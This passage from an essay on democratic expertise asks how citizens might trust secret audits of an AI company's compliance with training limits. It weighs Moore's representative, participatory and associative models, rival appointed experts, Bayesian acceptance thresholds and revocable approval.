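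Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, quotes a remark by the philosopher John Dewey that supports this division. Dewey said that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

In practice, questions of fact and questions of value overlap. Holst and Molander discuss the regulation of a toxin, where scientists must decide how many studies are enough to show that it is harmful. The answer depends partly on how serious a mistake would be, as Richard Rudner argued in 1953. Holst and Molander think that people can still separate most factual questions from questions of value. This will be easier if assessors publish their evidence and explain how they decided what counted as a breach, so that readers who disagree about how serious a mistake would be can reach their own conclusions.

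Another reply to the objection is that no realistic democracy could avoid depending on experts. Holst and Molander call this "the fact of expertise". They answer four worries from the political scientist Robert Dahl: that people can't agree on who the experts are, that political decisions are partly moral and nobody is a moral expert, that experts make mistakes, and that they may serve their own interests. To the last two, they reply that experts' mistakes and biases are a reason to hold experts accountable but don't make laypeople equally likely to be right.

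Some of their proposals concern experts' behaviour. Governments can require experts to use scientific methods where possible, set out the arguments for their conclusions and publish the background material, and can penalise sloppy work. These rules would improve many AI assessments, but confidentiality makes it hard to require publication of the background material. Someone competent would also have to identify the sloppy work, so citizens would still depend on experts, though no longer on the assessors alone.

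O'Neill has a different reply, which Bennett reports as the view that public trust is valuable only when people place it in the trustworthy. By that standard, a ritual that let citizens watch a poor inspection would achieve nothing, however confident it made them. This is a good argument against rituals like that, but it doesn't refute the German judgment, because ordinary people who watch a count make fraud harder as well as gaining a reason for trust.

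### Three ways to question experts

Even a reliable inspection doesn't settle who gets to question the inspectors. Moore describes three ways for a democracy to organise this:

- In the representative model, elected politicians authorise experts and question them on the public's behalf.
- In the participatory model, new institutions bring citizens and experts together, as a citizens' panel might.
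- In the associative model, campaign groups and social movements organise expert knowledge around their own aims.

A parliamentary committee that questioned Company X's assessors would fit the representative model. Its members wouldn't need to know how to audit a training run. Moore thinks laypeople can learn enough of a field's language to question its experts, although he calls this demanding. The committee could also hear secret evidence that a newspaper couldn't. But voters who distrust the governing party may not trust a committee that it controls.

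Participation can uncover facts that experts miss. After Chernobyl, radioactive fallout reached sheep farms in Cumbria, England, and Moore notes that government experts failed to recognise what local farmers knew. Similarly, a driver who delivers equipment to Company X might know about a building that isn't on the assessors' list. A panel of citizens would be much less useful for judging whether the training records were genuine.

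Groups in the associative model can hire people with the necessary skills, and their supporters already have some reason to trust them. Their main weakness is access. A campaign group's cryptographer can study a published proof, but Company X doesn't have to let her into the data centre.

### Rival experts and revocable acceptance

A middle position would let groups with opposing interests each appoint an expert with access to check Company X. Citizens wouldn't have to check it themselves, but they would have to be able to withdraw their acceptance later. This wouldn't satisfy the German Court's rule for elections, and the Court has no reason to replace that rule, since counting paper ballots works well. The middle position is meant for systems that laypeople can't check by any method.

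One advantage of the middle position is that citizens wouldn't have to agree on who the best experts are. David Estlund, a philosopher whom Holst and Molander discuss, argues that rule by experts can't be legitimate because people will always disagree about who qualifies. Under the middle position, an industry association and a campaign group could appoint different experts, who would only investigate and report, leaving the decision to others.

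Rival experts could also provide better evidence. In the earlier illustration, a clean report left a 4.5% chance of a breach. Suppose a campaign group then sends its own expert, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first assessors'. She would catch 80% of breaches but also raise a false alarm about 30% of companies that kept to the limit. If she finds nothing, the chance of a breach falls to 1.3%. If she reports a breach, it rises to 11%, well above the citizen's threshold.

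Almost nine in ten of this expert's alarms would be false in that situation. The citizen should still take an alarm seriously, because a missed breach would be so harmful, but she should also wait for the company's answer if she can. She could safely ignore a group that reported a breach every time.

An expert's concern for her reputation limits how far she will go to please the group that appointed her. Moore describes experts as having divided loyalties, since they answer to their colleagues as well as their employers. Even experts who work for campaigners usually want to keep their colleagues' respect. This restraint is weaker when the evidence is secret, because colleagues can't see whether an expert has exaggerated.

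The position has some serious drawbacks. Every expert is another person who could leak Company X's secrets, so someone has to vet them. If the company does the vetting, it can exclude its toughest critics. OpenAI, for example, chose Transluce as an assessor and could reject individual members of Transluce's team. An independent regulator could do the vetting instead and publish the number of people it rejected.

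Somebody also has to decide which groups may appoint an expert. A data centre can't admit one from every group that wants to send one, and wealthy organisations will find it easier to hire good people. Bennett's third person, who suspects that experts overlook her community, may not belong to any group that could afford an expert. Public funding would help, but at first there may be too few qualified people who don't depend on AI companies.

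Rivals can be given access without being given a veto. If any group could block a release by objecting, a group opposed to all advanced AI would block every release. Appointed experts should be free to publish their findings and reasons, subject to narrow security limits, but an elected body or its regulator should decide whether the release goes ahead.

The ability to revoke approval would change the threshold. Suppose the authorities could withdraw a model as soon as someone discovered a breach, and that this would halve the harm from wrongly accepting the company's claim. Wrongly accepting the claim would then be 10 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, down from 20 times, and a citizen could tolerate a 9.1% chance of a breach. She could accept even the report from the assessors with restricted access, which left a 7.6% chance.

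A promise to reconsider limits the harm from a mistake only if someone keeps looking for breaches after the release and withdrawing the model would stop the harm. Nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied or that the company has published for anyone to download. In those cases, the promise does little to limit the harm, and the citizen should keep her original threshold for accepting the arrangement.

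Revoking acceptance can also become harder over time. If hospitals and schools come to depend on Company X's model, shutting it down by mistake will do much more harm than mistakenly refusing to release it would have done. If it does five times as much harm and nothing else changes, the cost ratio falls from 20 to 4. Citizens would then have to tolerate a 20% chance of a breach, even though the evidence about the company hadn't improved. The German judges faced a version of this problem when they let the 2005 parliament stay in office.

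As a precaution, the authorities could limit how much anyone relies on the model until rival experts have examined it, and require hospitals to keep a working alternative. They could also make permission expire after a fixed period, so that Company X would have to let the experts back in to renew it.
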